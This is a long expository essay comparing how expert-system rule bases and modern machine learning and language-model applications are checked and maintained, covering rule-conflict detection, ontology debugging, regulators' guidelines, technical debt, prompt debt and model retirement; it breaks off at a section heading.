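James Taylor, at one time a vice president of the software vendor Fair Isaac, argued in *Self-service Rule Maintenance for the Real World* (2002) that business staff should edit the rules themselves, because they are the first to notice that a new law or a competitor's offer has made a rule out of date. He also warned that changes would conflict if everyone had access. He listed conflict detection among the features of full development environments, such as Fair Isaac's Blaze Advisor, which suited programmers, but not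 among those of the simpler editors meant for business staff, who would have needed it more.

Vendors have since put some checks into ordinary modelling tools. According to its manual, Sparx Systems' software uses a table's hit policy to determine whether the rules have gaps or overlaps. In *Decision Tables, Part 2*, Ross advises companies to check their tables closely, preferably with automated help, because even carefully designed ones are prone to anomalies.

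In *Towards Inconsistency Measurement in Business Rule Bases*, Corea and Thimm (2019) cite a case study at a large insurance company in which 27 percent of the rules examined contained modelling errors. A company with hundreds of faulty rules has to decide which to repair first, so Corea and Thimm developed a way to measure how much each rule contributes to the contradictions in the rule base.

In their example, a platinum customer has a mental condition, and the company has three rules:

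- Rule 1: every customer can enter into a contract.
- Rule 2: a person with a mental condition cannot enter into a contract.
- Rule 3: a person with a mental condition is not a platinum customer.

There are two contradictions. The first involves four items: Rules 1 and 2, and the facts that the person is a customer and has a mental condition. The second involves three: Rule 3, and the facts that the person has a mental condition and is a platinum customer. An established measure divides the blame for each contradiction equally among its items. The fact that the person has a mental condition appears in both, so it receives the highest score, 1/4 + 1/3 ≈ 0.58. A company following this measure would therefore start by deleting that fact about its customer.

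Corea and Thimm's version gives facts a score of zero and transfers their share to the rules. Rules 1 and 2 score 0.56 each, and Rule 3 scores 0.89. Rule 3 ranks first because the company must change it to resolve the second contradiction, whereas changing either of two rules would resolve the first. However, the ranking depends only on logic, and a law might require the company to keep the highest-scoring rule. *Measuring Inconsistency over Sequences of Business Rule Cases* (2021) extends the measurement from one customer's case to a series of cases.

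Tax offices have a further reason to check their rules because they must apply the law as written. *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (2023) describes checks based on practice at the Dutch tax administration. Specialists look for rules whose conditions contradict each other, and can check whether the system can produce every output. If it can't, they see which values it can't produce, such as the start and end dates of an interest period.

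Researchers also still use the old list of anomalies. Paschke, in *Verification, Validation and Integrity of Distributed and Interchanged Rule Based Policies*, reviews it for contracts and policies that organizations exchange over the web. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) checks ethical decision-making rules for incompleteness, inconsistency, circularity and redundancy, though it has only six rules to check, or 12 after conversion to a standard form.

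### Ontologies

An ontology is a formal vocabulary of classes and the relations between them, which lets different programs use the same terms in the same way. Hospitals use ontologies of diseases, for example. The counterpart of a conflict is an unsatisfiable class, one that cannot have any members. Suppose a university's ontology contains these statements:

1. Every teaching assistant is an employee.
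2. Every employee is staff.
3. Every teaching assistant is enrolled.
4. Everyone enrolled is a student.
5. Nobody is both staff and a student.
6. Every professor is staff.

A program called a reasoner can infer that teaching assistants would have to be both staff and students, so the class must be empty. In an ontology with thousands of statements, the engineer also needs to know which ones are responsible. A simple method is to remove each statement in turn, run the reasoner again, and put the statement back only if the class is no longer unsatisfiable. Here, only statement 6 stays out. The other five form a minimal set that causes the fault, and changing any one of them in the right way would repair it. As with Preece's example of the enrolled teaching assistant, the most likely mistake is statement 5.

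There may be several such sets, and the method finds only one. To find the rest, researchers adapted a procedure that Raymond Reiter published in 1987 for diagnosing faulty devices. This part of ontology debugging therefore grew more out of research on diagnosis than on rule checking.

Other checks flag suspicious patterns that may not be logical errors. OOPS!, an online scanner from the Technical University of Madrid, reports problems such as cycles in the class hierarchy, which resemble circular rules, and unconnected classes, which resemble unused conclusions.

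At least one researcher, Frank van Harmelen, worked in both fields. In his 1997 paper *Applying rule-base anomalies to KADS inference structures*, he complained that the anomalies were defined only for rules, and he restated the definitions for more general models of how an expert reasons. He later co-wrote the official overview of OWL, the main language for ontologies on the web.

### Clinical guidelines

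Hospitals kept using rules because medical authorities publish guidelines that doctors are expected to follow. Lamy, Ellini and colleagues tested a program that compared doctors' prescriptions for type 2 diabetes with the French guideline (*Use of the C4.5 machine learning algorithm*, 2013, first published in 2008). Citing Preece, they distinguish inspecting rules from running a system on test cases. Inspection could not show that there were no errors, and experts could not review enough test cases by hand.

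They used a learning algorithm to summarize the program's behaviour. They generated nearly every combination of inputs, limiting measurements such as blood sugar to the ranges the guideline distinguished, and ran the program on all 147,680 cases. An earlier test, written by hand, had used 796. From the results, the algorithm built a decision tree that reproduced the program's answers without error. After simplification, the tree had 60 nodes, few enough for two physicians to compare it with the guideline, and they found no discrepancies. When the researchers deliberately deleted rules from the program, the physicians noticed the effects in the tree, but the researchers did not report how many rules they had deleted.

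Lamy and colleagues point out that the method would work on a neural network because it uses only inputs and outputs. The method becomes impractical when there are too many inputs, as in the guideline for high blood pressure. The algorithm also could not learn a condition such as "two or more risk factors from a list" unless someone supplied the number of risk factors as an extra input.

A guideline can itself have missing rules. *Using data mining techniques to explore physicians' therapeutic decisions* filled gaps in an older diabetes guideline by learning 27 rules from the records of 463 patients. One gap concerned patients already taking three drugs, a treatment the guideline did not describe as useful. Doctors were prescribing it anyway in 2003 and 2004, and the 2006 guideline confirmed its value. The ONCOCIN checker had left such gaps for an expert to fill. Filling them from past prescriptions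 works only if those prescriptions were good.

Testers have also used guidelines to check systems whose internal workings they could not inspect. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* describes a plan to test Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, with invented patients who together covered every path through the Dutch guideline for colorectal cancer.

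### Cloud access policies

Companies that store data with a cloud provider write policies that control who may read or change it. On Amazon's cloud, a rule that denies access overrides any rule that allows it, and a request that matches no rule is denied. Amazon has in effect chosen one hit policy for everyone, so conflicts and gaps never leave the outcome undefined, though a company's access policy can still let in the wrong people.

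Suppose only the accounts department should read a payroll file, but an administrator writes a policy that admits everyone who does not work in sales. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, can look for a request x such that

allowed(x) and not accounts(x).

Here it would find an engineer, for example. If it completes its search and finds nobody, it has proved that the policy meets the requirement for every possible request.

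Amazon's engineers described a checker of this kind, Zelkova, in 2018. Its solvers came from research on verifying hardware and software. Zelkova also needs a specification, which developers of expert systems seldom had. Security requirements are easier to specify than medical judgement, and many customers share the same requirements, such as preventing outsiders from reading a file.

### Language-model answers and company rules

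Since about 2024, researchers and companies have used solvers to check what chatbots tell customers. Suppose a bank lends only to people aged 18 or over, and its chatbot promises a loan to a 17-year-old. The checking system translates the policy into "if approved, then age is at least 18" and the chatbot's answer into "age is 17, and approved". The solver finds that these cannot both be true, and the bank can block the answer. The solver would not flag an answer that refused a 30-year-old because of her age, since this rule doesn't require the bank to approve anyone.

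In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026), a language model translates a policy document into formal rules, then translates questions and answers into the same notation. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, give the solver a larger role. The language model only extracts the facts of a case, and the solver makes the decision. In most of their tests, this did better than including the policy in the model's instructions or turning it into ordinary program code, and it used about a tenth as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The design resembles a 1980s expert system, with the language model taking over the questioning of the user.

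The solver reasons reliably, but from rules that may have been mistranslated. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) points out that no check on a translation from ordinary language can give a formal guarantee, because ordinary language is often ambiguous. It proposes testing each translated rule on concrete examples. If a puzzle forbids two technicians from repairing the same type of machine, the language model generates a case in which both repair televisions, and the solver checks that the formal rule excludes it. With GPT-4, a 2023 model, this method solved 71.3 percent of a set of law-school puzzles, compared with 43 percent for the best earlier system, and every answer that passed its checks was correct.

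*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) has a language model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine several times, with a setting that encourages variety. If the versions differ in meaning, the requirement is probably ambiguous and someone should rewrite it. Vanthienen's tables had exposed ambiguities in a Belgian bill, but people had to translate the bill into tables by hand.

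When a check misses a violation, the fault may be in the formal rule or in the facts taken from the document. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks documents against an organization's policies, uses a language model to determine which is wrong and correct it. Other policies cannot be fully translated into logic. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) gives the example of a rule that a website must remove a post if it is both hateful and an immediate threat. Logic can represent "both" but not "hateful", so a language model has to judge whether the post is hateful. The written behaviour rules that AI companies give their models contain many such words.

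### Why rule checking survived here

All these systems contain rules that a program can read, or start from written rules that someone can translate. Checking requires such rules, but they are not sufficient. XCON's rules were also explicit, but they depended on a firing order that the checkers ignored. Decision tables either make the order irrelevant or specify it in the hit policy, so a checker can work out what the system will do.

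Regulation helps explain why rules survive in tax, benefits and medicine, where an office or hospital must be able to show that it followed a published text. It explains less about discounts or a company's internal access policies, where the more likely reason is that someone has to keep editing the rules. A person who changes one row of a decision table benefits immediately from a warning that it now overlaps another, especially if the warning appears in the table editor. Developers correct a neural network by retraining it rather than by editing individual rules.

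It is harder to establish how many of these people use the checks. A manual can show that a tool detects overlaps, but not that customers act on its reports. In 2016 the open-source table editor that Calvanese and colleagues extended had no such check until they added one. The insurer's 27 percent also suggests that rule bases with many errors remained in use long after researchers learned how to find some of them.

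## Whether later work on neural networks used the earlier literature

Rule checking continued where people still wrote rules. Engineers who wanted to check neural networks had to decide whether the expert-system literature was useful to them. Aerospace research, the reference lists of later reviews and recent documents from the US nuclear regulator each give partial evidence of whether these engineers knew about that literature.

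### Neural networks in flight control

NASA supported research on both expert systems and neural networks. John Rushby wrote his 1988 report for the agency on the quality of AI software, and by the 2000s NASA engineers were testing neural networks in an adaptive flight controller on a modified F-15 fighter. In one test, they simulated a failed tail surface to see how the controller adapted.

In *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), Borg, Englund and colleagues reviewed this work for the car industry. They were researchers and engineers in Sweden, some at Volvo, who wanted to check the deep neural networks that interpret a car's camera images. The industry's safety standard required engineers to inspect source code and measure how much of it their tests ran. Neither requirement suits a neural network, because its behaviour depends on its weights.

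Borg and colleagues started with 14 papers and followed citations backward and forward until they had 64. Of these, 29 dated from 2002 to 2007 and mostly concerned flight controllers, and 25 dated from 2013 to 2016 and mostly concerned cars. Borg and colleagues advised car makers to learn from the aerospace work, since aerospace safety standards had made similar demands.

Borg and colleagues kept only papers about systems based on machine learning, so they would have discarded a paper on rule bases even if a reference had led them to it. The oldest of the 64 papers they kept dates from 2000, but because of this selection rule, the date is weak evidence of a break with the expert-system literature. Their full list of 113 references is better evidence because it also includes background reading. Four of these works predate 2000, and none of the 113 has a title about checking expert systems.

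Flight-control researchers had a technical reason to look outside the expert-system literature. An adaptive controller keeps changing its weights during a flight, so they had to show that the aircraft would remain stable as the weights changed. Rule checkers were designed for rules that stayed the same during the check. Control theory had methods for proving stability, and statistics had methods for estimating how far to trust an output.

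### Taylor's "knowledge requirements"

The closest resemblance to expert-system work is in a 2006 book edited by Brian Taylor, from a project that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center sponsored. According to Borg and colleagues, Taylor concluded that five parts of normal practice had to change for neural networks:

- Configuration management, the record of exactly which version engineers are testing, had to cover the training data, the network's architecture and the learning algorithm.
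- Requirements had to state what the network should learn ("knowledge requirements") and how it should acquire and use that knowledge ("control requirements").
- Design documents had to justify the choice of data and architecture.
- Verification and validation had to be part of a cycle of repeated training, because a waterfall process would not work.
- Testing had to establish whether the network had learned what the knowledge requirements specified, and whether another architecture would have learned better.

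The requirement that asthma never lower a pneumonia patient's predicted risk would be a knowledge requirement. A doctor would have had to write it down, much as experts once dictated rules to knowledge engineers.

Gilstrap had made a similar argument to Goddard's expert-system developers about 15 years earlier, urging them to write requirements and build checking into a series of prototypes. Taylor's project may have taken these ideas from that earlier work, but it could as easily have taken them from ordinary software engineering, where both were familiar. The demands about training data and architecture had little precedent in handwritten rule bases.

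Despite calls for requirements, Borg and colleagues found no method for specifying them when they matched the solutions in the 64 papers they reviewed to the problems. At their workshops, Swedish car engineers were still asking whether a network's requirements should include accuracy targets.

Rushby had given expert-system researchers a partial answer by dividing requirements into minimum and desired ones. The workshops used the example of a network that detects animals on the road. If the network misses an animal, the car may hit it, and if the network detects one that isn't there, the car may brake and be struck from behind. Under Rushby's scheme, the share of animals detected would be a desired requirement. A minimum requirement might forbid emergency braking based on a single image, and a conventional program around the network could enforce that.

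Rushby is not among the 113 references. This omission is more telling than most because the older literature could have helped with the engineers' question. It would not have solved their whole problem, since nobody can specify what counts as an animal in terms of pixels.

### From aircraft to cars

Borg and colleagues' advice implies that car makers had overlooked the aerospace research. If they had, a change from rules to learned models cannot be the reason, because both industries were using neural networks. A more likely cause would be that their engineers belonged to separate communities. This would also support turnover as an explanation for the earlier break, by showing that knowledge can fail to reach new people even when the technology is broadly the same.

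The evidence for this second break is limited, however. Borg and colleagues did not ask car makers whether they knew the aerospace papers. The networks in cars also differed from those in the aerospace papers in that they could have hundreds of millions of weights and usually stopped learning before release.

Practitioners may also have had doubts about the aerospace methods. Borg and colleagues surveyed 49 people who worked on safety-critical systems, 20 of them mainly in the car industry and 14 in aerospace. Only ten thought their organization was well prepared to check machine learning. The respondents rated simulated test cases as the most promising approach and probabilistic methods as the least promising, although probabilistic methods had been especially popular in the papers of 2002 to 2007. One aerospace manager said that what people now called machine learning had been called neural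 nets 30 years earlier.

### A count of 244 works

In *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021) covered both expert systems and learned models. They searched nine branches of AI for work from 1985 to 2021 on assurance, validation, verification or testing. Their table of methods has 244 entries, divided as follows.

| Published | Entries | On expert systems | Share |
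|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 1999 | 37 | 27 | 73 percent |
| 2000 to 2009 | 33 | 11 | 33 percent |
| 2010 to 2021 | 174 | 2 | 1 percent |

The share would have fallen even if expert-system research had continued at the same rate, because work on learned models grew so fast. But the number of expert-system entries fell too, from 27 to 11 to 2. Batarseh and his former supervisor, Avelino Gonzalez, wrote both of the last two. The survey therefore shows that someone trained in the older field could include its literature in a review of modern AI, but not that anyone besides Gonzalez and his students was reading it.

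The decline was smaller than the count suggests, because some of the work continued under other names. For example, the table omits Calvanese and colleagues' 2016 method for finding overlaps and gaps in decision tables, which serves much the same purpose as the ONCOCIN checker. A search for "expert systems" or "knowledge-based systems" could easily miss it.

The table has gaps at both ends of the period. It leaves out CHECK, EVA and KB-Reducer, Rushby's NASA report, and the 1995 guidelines for nuclear power and highways. It also leaves out Reluplex, a 2017 program for proving properties of neural networks, which Borg and colleagues did find. Batarseh and colleagues plainly knew the expert-system field, so a missing entry should not be treated as proof of ignorance.

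The list of works is more useful than the scores. Each work could earn one point on each of ten measures, including whether it supplied a large dataset, whether it was free of obvious limitations, whether its authors declared results and, separately, whether they declared success. The 40 entries on expert systems average 3.9 points and none exceeds 7, while the other 204 average 5.1. A 2020 report on deep learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency scored 9.

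A measure that gives higher scores for large datasets will favour machine learning, which depends on them. It can also undervalue work that readers find useful for other reasons. For example, Batarseh and colleagues took their definitions of verification and validation from a paper by Gonzalez and Valerie Barr, but what appears to be the same paper scored 1 on the measure.

They also drew trend lines to forecast the amount of research in each of 11 categories. The smallest p-value is 0.15, and for expert systems it is 0.97. Statisticians usually require a value below 0.05, so none of the lines is a sound basis for a forecast.

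### The nuclear regulator's recent documents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a good test of institutional memory because it published its own guidelines for checking expert systems in 1995. In the fifth volume, the NRC stated that the guidelines could also apply to conventional software and to "all kinds" of AI systems.

Idaho National Laboratory prepared the NRC's *Exploring Advanced Computational Tools and Techniques with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2022), which lists about 180 references but not the 1995 guidelines. The laboratory did cite an even older work, a 1963 paper on grouping similar data. It also cited four recent publications by the Electric Power Research Institute, which had sponsored the guidelines with the NRC.

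One reference, a 2002 paper by Park and Seong, does describe a tool for acquiring and verifying the knowledge in a system that processes a plant's alarms. The laboratory listed it as an application of AI in plant operation rather than as a source of checking methods. The laboratory was looking for uses for machine learning, so it had less reason to cite testing guidelines than if it had been writing about testing.

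A presentation by the NRC data scientist Matt Dennis is more revealing because it deals with how the agency should evaluate AI. In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, Dennis (2025) names two previous evaluations that inform the requirements for modern systems. One is NUREG/CR-6895, from the same series of contractor reports as the 1995 guidelines, NUREG/CR-6316. NRC staff had therefore looked through the agency's records for precedents, but both evaluations they chose were of machine learning.

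The neglected guidelines would have been relevant to an example that regulators from Canada, Britain and the United States used in 2024. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee and White, 2024), which Dennis helped write, describes a hypothetical operator installing an AI system in a control room to help staff make decisions, and states that no specific standards exist for this. The 1995 guidelines were not a standard, so this may be strictly true, but Mirsky and colleagues had tried their scenario procedure on "System A", a program that helped control-room staff choose emergency procedures.

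### Why the guidelines were easy to miss

The meaning of "AI" had changed. Lee and White define it as technologies that learn from data or experience. They use "automation" for systems that follow preset rules, such as those that shut a reactor down when a measurement passes a limit. Under this definition, most expert systems are not AI. When Lee and White write that existing safety guidance was not written with AI in mind, their definition excludes the kind of AI that the 1995 guidelines covered.

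The agency drew a similar line for its own software. In a plan for complying with federal AI policy, the NRC (2025) excludes "if this, then that" response systems from its definition of AI. An expert system that chains hundreds of rules together might still qualify, because the definition also covers machines that make recommendations, but a reader would not naturally think of one.

The NRC's assessment of gaps in its rules would also have missed the guidelines. Southwest Research Institute carried out the assessment, which NEI Magazine says informed the agency's AI programme. According to the NRC, it covered the agency's regulations and more than 500 Regulatory Guides, which give official advice on how to meet the regulations. The 1995 guidelines were a contractor's report and belonged to neither group.

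The vocabulary is still changing. According to the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* web page, an executive order of September 2026 requires the agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. A later search of the agency's website for only one term may miss documents that use the other, just as a search for "machine learning" today would probably miss guidelines for "expert system software".

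These explanations could be true even if no one forgot the earlier work. An NRC engineer might remember the 1995 guidelines well but consider them irrelevant to neural networks, and the only way to find out is to ask the staff. For newcomers, though, the effect is the same as forgetting, because neither the 2022 reference list nor Dennis's list of precedents would lead them to the guidelines.

### Which procedures reappeared

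Several of the old procedures have counterparts in the documents of 2024 and 2025, even without a citation.

| 1995 guidelines | Counterpart in 2024 or 2025 |
|---|---|
| Check more strictly if the system is complex or needs high integrity | Examine a system more closely if its failure matters more or it acts with less human involvement |
| Use conventional methods for everything except the knowledge base | Apply existing standards where possible, then look for what they leave uncovered |
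| Demonstrate the system on realistic and difficult scenarios | Develop guidance on systematic testing for rare events |
| Rerun trusted cases after a change | Control changes and maintain the model so that its performance does not decline |
| Examine the rules without running them | Develop guidance on data quality |

The advice in each of the first four pairs is similar, but it probably comes from a common source. SAIC built the 1995 guidelines largely from techniques for conventional software, and Lee and White recommend starting from standards for digital safety systems. Engineers could have arrived at both sets of advice without any knowledge passing from work on expert systems to work on neural networks.

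The last pair, checking rules and inspecting training data, is only a loose match. Rules and training data both supply a system's knowledge, so it makes sense to inspect them before relying on the output. But a rule checker can prove that two rules conflict, while inspecting the data cannot establish what a network will learn from it. The procedures that carried over were therefore those that had never depended on rules.

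The NRC has also not yet replaced the most practical feature of the old guidelines, their 16 packages of methods. In September 2025 an NRC working group was still considering nine options for AI guidance, ranging from a desk guide for staff to new regulations. Dennis reported that, without guidance, applicants and evaluators had difficulty judging whether an application was complete. The 1995 packages would have provided a worked example of how to organize such guidance, although they could not have shown how to test a neural network's weights.

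## Maintenance debt in machine learning systems compared with XCON

Digital's engineers spent the 1980s revising XCON's rules to keep up with its products. Learned models need upkeep too, because the data they depend on keep changing. In a Google workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, Sculley and colleagues (2014) warned that these systems are quick to build but can be very expensive to maintain. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992 to describe shortcuts that save work now but cause extra work later, like interest on a loan.

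In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues gave a fuller account of maintenance debt, based on their experience at Google. They did not report how many hours maintenance took, and they conceded that the metaphor of technical debt provides no strict way to measure it.

### What happens when an input disappears

A learned model combines its inputs, so a change to one can alter the importance of the others. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

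Suppose the bank's model calculates an applicant's risk from missed payments (m) and credit-card debt (c), each measured in standard deviations above the average:

score = 0.5m + 0.3c.

The bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.6. People who miss payments (m) also tend to have card debt (c), with a correlation of 0.8 between the two inputs. The bank then loses access to the card data and retrains the model on missed payments alone. Since the best estimate of c from m is 0.8m, the new weight on missed payments is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74.

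Anna and Ben have both missed more payments than average (m = 1). Anna has little card debt (c = −1) and Ben has a lot (c = 1). The table also shows what happens if the card data stop arriving, nobody notices, and the software fills in the average, c = 0.

| | Weight on missed payments | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.20 (approved) | 0.80 (refused) |
| Card debt removed, model retrained | 0.74 | 0.74 (refused) | 0.74 (refused) |
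| Card data stop arriving, model unchanged | 0.50 | 0.50 (approved) | 0.50 (approved) |

Retraining reverses the decision on Anna and the unnoticed failure reverses the one on Ben, although nobody edited the weight on missed payments in either case.

The slogan is too strong for a model this simple. A third input uncorrelated with the other two would have kept the same weight. The slogan fits a large neural network better, because retraining can change all of its weights.

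### Connections that nobody recorded

Other debts come from connections between a model and the systems around it. Suppose the bank's marketing department starts using the risk score to decide who receives credit-card offers, without telling the model's developers. Sculley and colleagues call such a department an undeclared consumer. When the developers improve the model, they may disrupt the marketing campaign without knowing it exists. Access controls would force the department to identify itself.

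A model can depend on data in equally obscure ways. In one of their examples, a company adopts new product numbers but leaves both the old and new numbers in the model as inputs. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and predictions for older products get worse. Correcting another team's data can also cause new mistakes, because a model trained on slightly wrong data has learned to compensate for the error. Engineers can avoid this by using a fixed copy of the data until they have tested the new version.

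Feedback loops arise when a model influences the data it later learns from. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so if its model wrongly refuses the self-employed, the bank will collect little evidence of the mistake. Two models can also affect each other through the outside world, as when models at competing investment firms respond to each other's trades.

Much of the maintenance has little to do with learning. As an illustration, Sculley and colleagues suggest that a mature system might contain at most 5 percent machine learning code and at least 95 percent "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. Glue code ties a system to one package, so trying alternatives takes a lot of work.

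### The ML Test Score

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) turned Google's experience into a checklist of 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, the infrastructure that trains and runs the model, and monitoring after release. One test checks whether predictions are good enough for each important group of users, and another checks whether engineers can quickly return to an earlier model.

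A team gets half a point for carrying out a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals:

score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring).

A team with totals of 5, 4, 4.5 and 1 therefore scores 1, which on the checklist's scale means there may be serious holes in reliability. Automating two more data tests would leave the score at 1, but automating one more monitoring test would raise it to 2. Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they considered all four areas essential, though they recognized that an engineer's work might then not raise the score.

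Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that no test on their checklist was used by more than 80 percent of the teams. One team discovered a thousand-line file of untested code that produced its model's inputs. Another realized that it could not detect poor predictions confined to one country. The checklist helped teams find omissions, but it is less certain that a high score leads to fewer failures, because the only support Breck and colleagues report is that scores generally matched people's impressions of the systems.

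### Data validation and drift

To validate data automatically, engineers write a schema, a list of expectations that a program can check. For example, an adult should be between one and ten feet tall. Breck and colleagues suggest calculating initial limits from the training data and correcting them with knowledge of the subject. The program checks both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use. As with the rule checkers, someone has to declare impossible combinations, such as a pregnant male, because limits on individual inputs will not catch them.

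Limits also miss errors that produce plausible values. For example, the code that prepares training data might count missed payments over 12 months, while the code that handles live applications counts them over 24. Engineers call this training/serving skew. They can detect it by saving a sample of live inputs and comparing them with the values the training code produces for the same people. Breck and colleagues found that skew had caused problems for many teams, yet the test for it was among the least used.

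Data can also drift, meaning that their distribution changes over time. One simple check compares predictions with outcomes. If a model predicts that 40 of 1,000 borrowers will default and 70 do, chance is a very unlikely explanation. However, a useless model that gave every borrower a 4 percent risk would pass this check if 4 percent defaulted. Outcomes may also arrive late. Digital's assembly staff could see a faulty configuration when they received the order, whereas a bank may wait years for a loan to go bad.

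### Prompts and models that change underneath an application

Many developers now build applications on a language model that another company trains and runs. They control the model through prompts, the written instructions the application sends it, so they are again maintaining text that people can read.

Programmers sometimes admit to shortcuts in comments such as "TODO: refine the prompt template". *PromptDebt* (Aljohani and Do, 2025) examined 998 such comments from code collected in January 2024. Most described debt that was not specific to language models. Of the 181 that did concern problems specific to language models, 66 were about prompts, the largest category.

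*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 159 language-model projects with the same number of older machine learning projects and of conventional ones. Admissions of debt made up 3.95 percent of comments in the language-model projects, 4.10 percent in the older machine learning projects and 3.23 percent in the conventional ones. These differences are too small to mean much, because 44 percent of the flagged language-model comments checked by hand were false positives.

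Comments also reveal only the debt that programmers have noticed. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, argues that most prompt debt goes unnoticed, because without a specification nobody can tell when a prompt has failed. Gilstrap had made much the same complaint about expert systems. In May 2025 an unreviewed edit to the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, put political content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and requiring review of changes.

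A sensible edit to a prompt can change behavior it wasn't meant to affect. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) describes adding general rules to a prompt for answering questions from documents. With one small model, the number of answers that passed checks on citations and content fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable and may be less sensitive to such edits, but developers can find out only by testing.

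Changing the model can cause problems even when the prompt stays the same. Tursio, a company that sells database search software, had adjusted its prompts until they passed every test on GPT-4-32k. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same prompts passed 98 percent of tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 percent on GPT-4.5-preview. After the team rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The newer models were not necessarily worse, since the team had fitted the original prompts to the old model.

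Dingler blames the shortage of prompt tests partly on their cost, because every run requires paid calls to a model. This explanation is less convincing for a company like Tursio, whose customers already ask thousands of questions a day, while its test set has only 110. At an average of 33 calls per question, running the whole set would take about 3,600 calls.

Developers often cannot postpone the change because providers shut down old models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company that has had to replace models about every 12 months. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied public code changes that moved applications off retired models and estimated that developers made 82 percent of these changes after the shutdown date. In 94 percent of cases, they had to edit the program itself because it contained the model's name.

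Only 40 percent of the late changes that two reviewers confirmed as genuine were clearly repairs, and some of the applications may no longer have been in use. Kim therefore goes too far in describing these changes as coming after the application had started to fail. Other failures were easy to miss. One program that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time because its error handling hid the fact that its model was missing.

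A provider might also change a model without changing its name. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed the model, but language models often give different answers to the same request, so one failure is weak evidence of a change.

### XCON and learned systems side by side

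| | XCON | Model trained by its users | Application built on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Products, and about half the rules each year | Incoming data and the behaviour they record | The prompt and the provider's model |
| Who notices a fault | Assembly staff | Engineers, if monitoring alerts them; otherwise users | Developers, if a test fails; otherwise users |
| How far an edit can spread | To competing rules, wherever the same task recurs | To any prediction, after retraining | To any answer that uses the prompt |
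| What limits the effects | RIME's problem spaces and templates | Schemas, tests before release, and a return to the earlier model | Tests rerun for each new prompt or model |
| Whether engineers can locate the cause | Usually, from the sequence of rules that fired | Often to an input or data source, rarely to particular weights | To the prompt or the model, by changing one at a time |

XCON and machine learning systems are most alike in the second and third rows. XCON's maintainers could add a condition to one rule and unintentionally change when another fired, much as removing card debt as an input changed the weight on missed payments. In both cases, the person making the change could not see everything that depended on it.

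The similarity does not extend to repairs. A maintainer could correct XCON's power-supply rule without changing the text of any other rule. To correct a learned model, engineers usually have to retrain it or fine-tune it (continue its training on new examples), and either process can change answers that were already right. Breck and colleagues add that training twice on the same data often produces two different models, so engineers may struggle to tell the effect of a correction from random variation.

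Retraining has a large advantage when conditions change gradually and labelled cases are plentiful. A bank can update its model from last year's loans without anyone rewriting thousands of rules. Retraining would have helped Digital less, because a new part had no past orders to learn from, whereas an engineer could write a rule from the part's specification before the first sale.

Prompts restore some of XCON's convenience, since a developer can edit one sentence and leave the rest. Developers are also tempted again to add an exception for every complaint, and they have no record of fired rules to show which sentence produced an answer. Fine-tuned applications are harder to move to a new model. In Kim's data, replacing a retired model typically added 6 lines of code to a prompt-only application and 693 to a fine-tuned one, though only 62 changes were in the fine-tuned group.

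### Whether XCON's history would have changed the advice

Neither of the two main Google papers cites any work on expert systems. Sculley and colleagues list 17 references and Breck and colleagues list 20. The oldest reference in the Sculley paper is a 1998 book on common mistakes in software design. Both groups looked for precedents in conventional software engineering and at Google itself. They may not have known about XCON's maintenance, or may have thought it irrelevant to models without rules.

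Knowledge of XCON's history would probably not have changed most of the technical advice on maintenance debt in machine learning. That history has little relevance to training/serving skew or feedback loops, and conventional software engineering already recommended dividing programs into separate parts.

Earlier work on expert systems could have contributed more on staffing and measurement. Breck and colleagues warn that if one engineer retrains a model once or twice a year and then leaves, nobody else may be able to repeat the process. Gill and Weitz had raised the same problem with expert systems in the 1990s, yet none of the 28 tests Breck and colleagues propose covers who will maintain the model. Maintenance debt also lacks a measure, and Digital's count of the XCON rules changed each year suggests a partial one. A machine learning team could count how many of its inputs, data sources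 and settings change in a year.

Knowing the history would not guarantee that developers acted on it. Kim found 85 projects that had gone through more than one model retirement. These projects made 73 percent of their changes after the shutdown date, both the first time and on later occasions, although they made repairs sooner on the later occasions.

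## Tests and proofs that machine learning engineers developed after 2015

A maintainer who retrains a model or edits a prompt needs to know whether the change has broken anything. Measuring accuracy on a held-out test set helps but can miss rare faults. From 2017 onward, engineers published several other ways to check learned models, some of which closely resemble methods expert-system developers had used.

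### Rule coverage and neuron coverage

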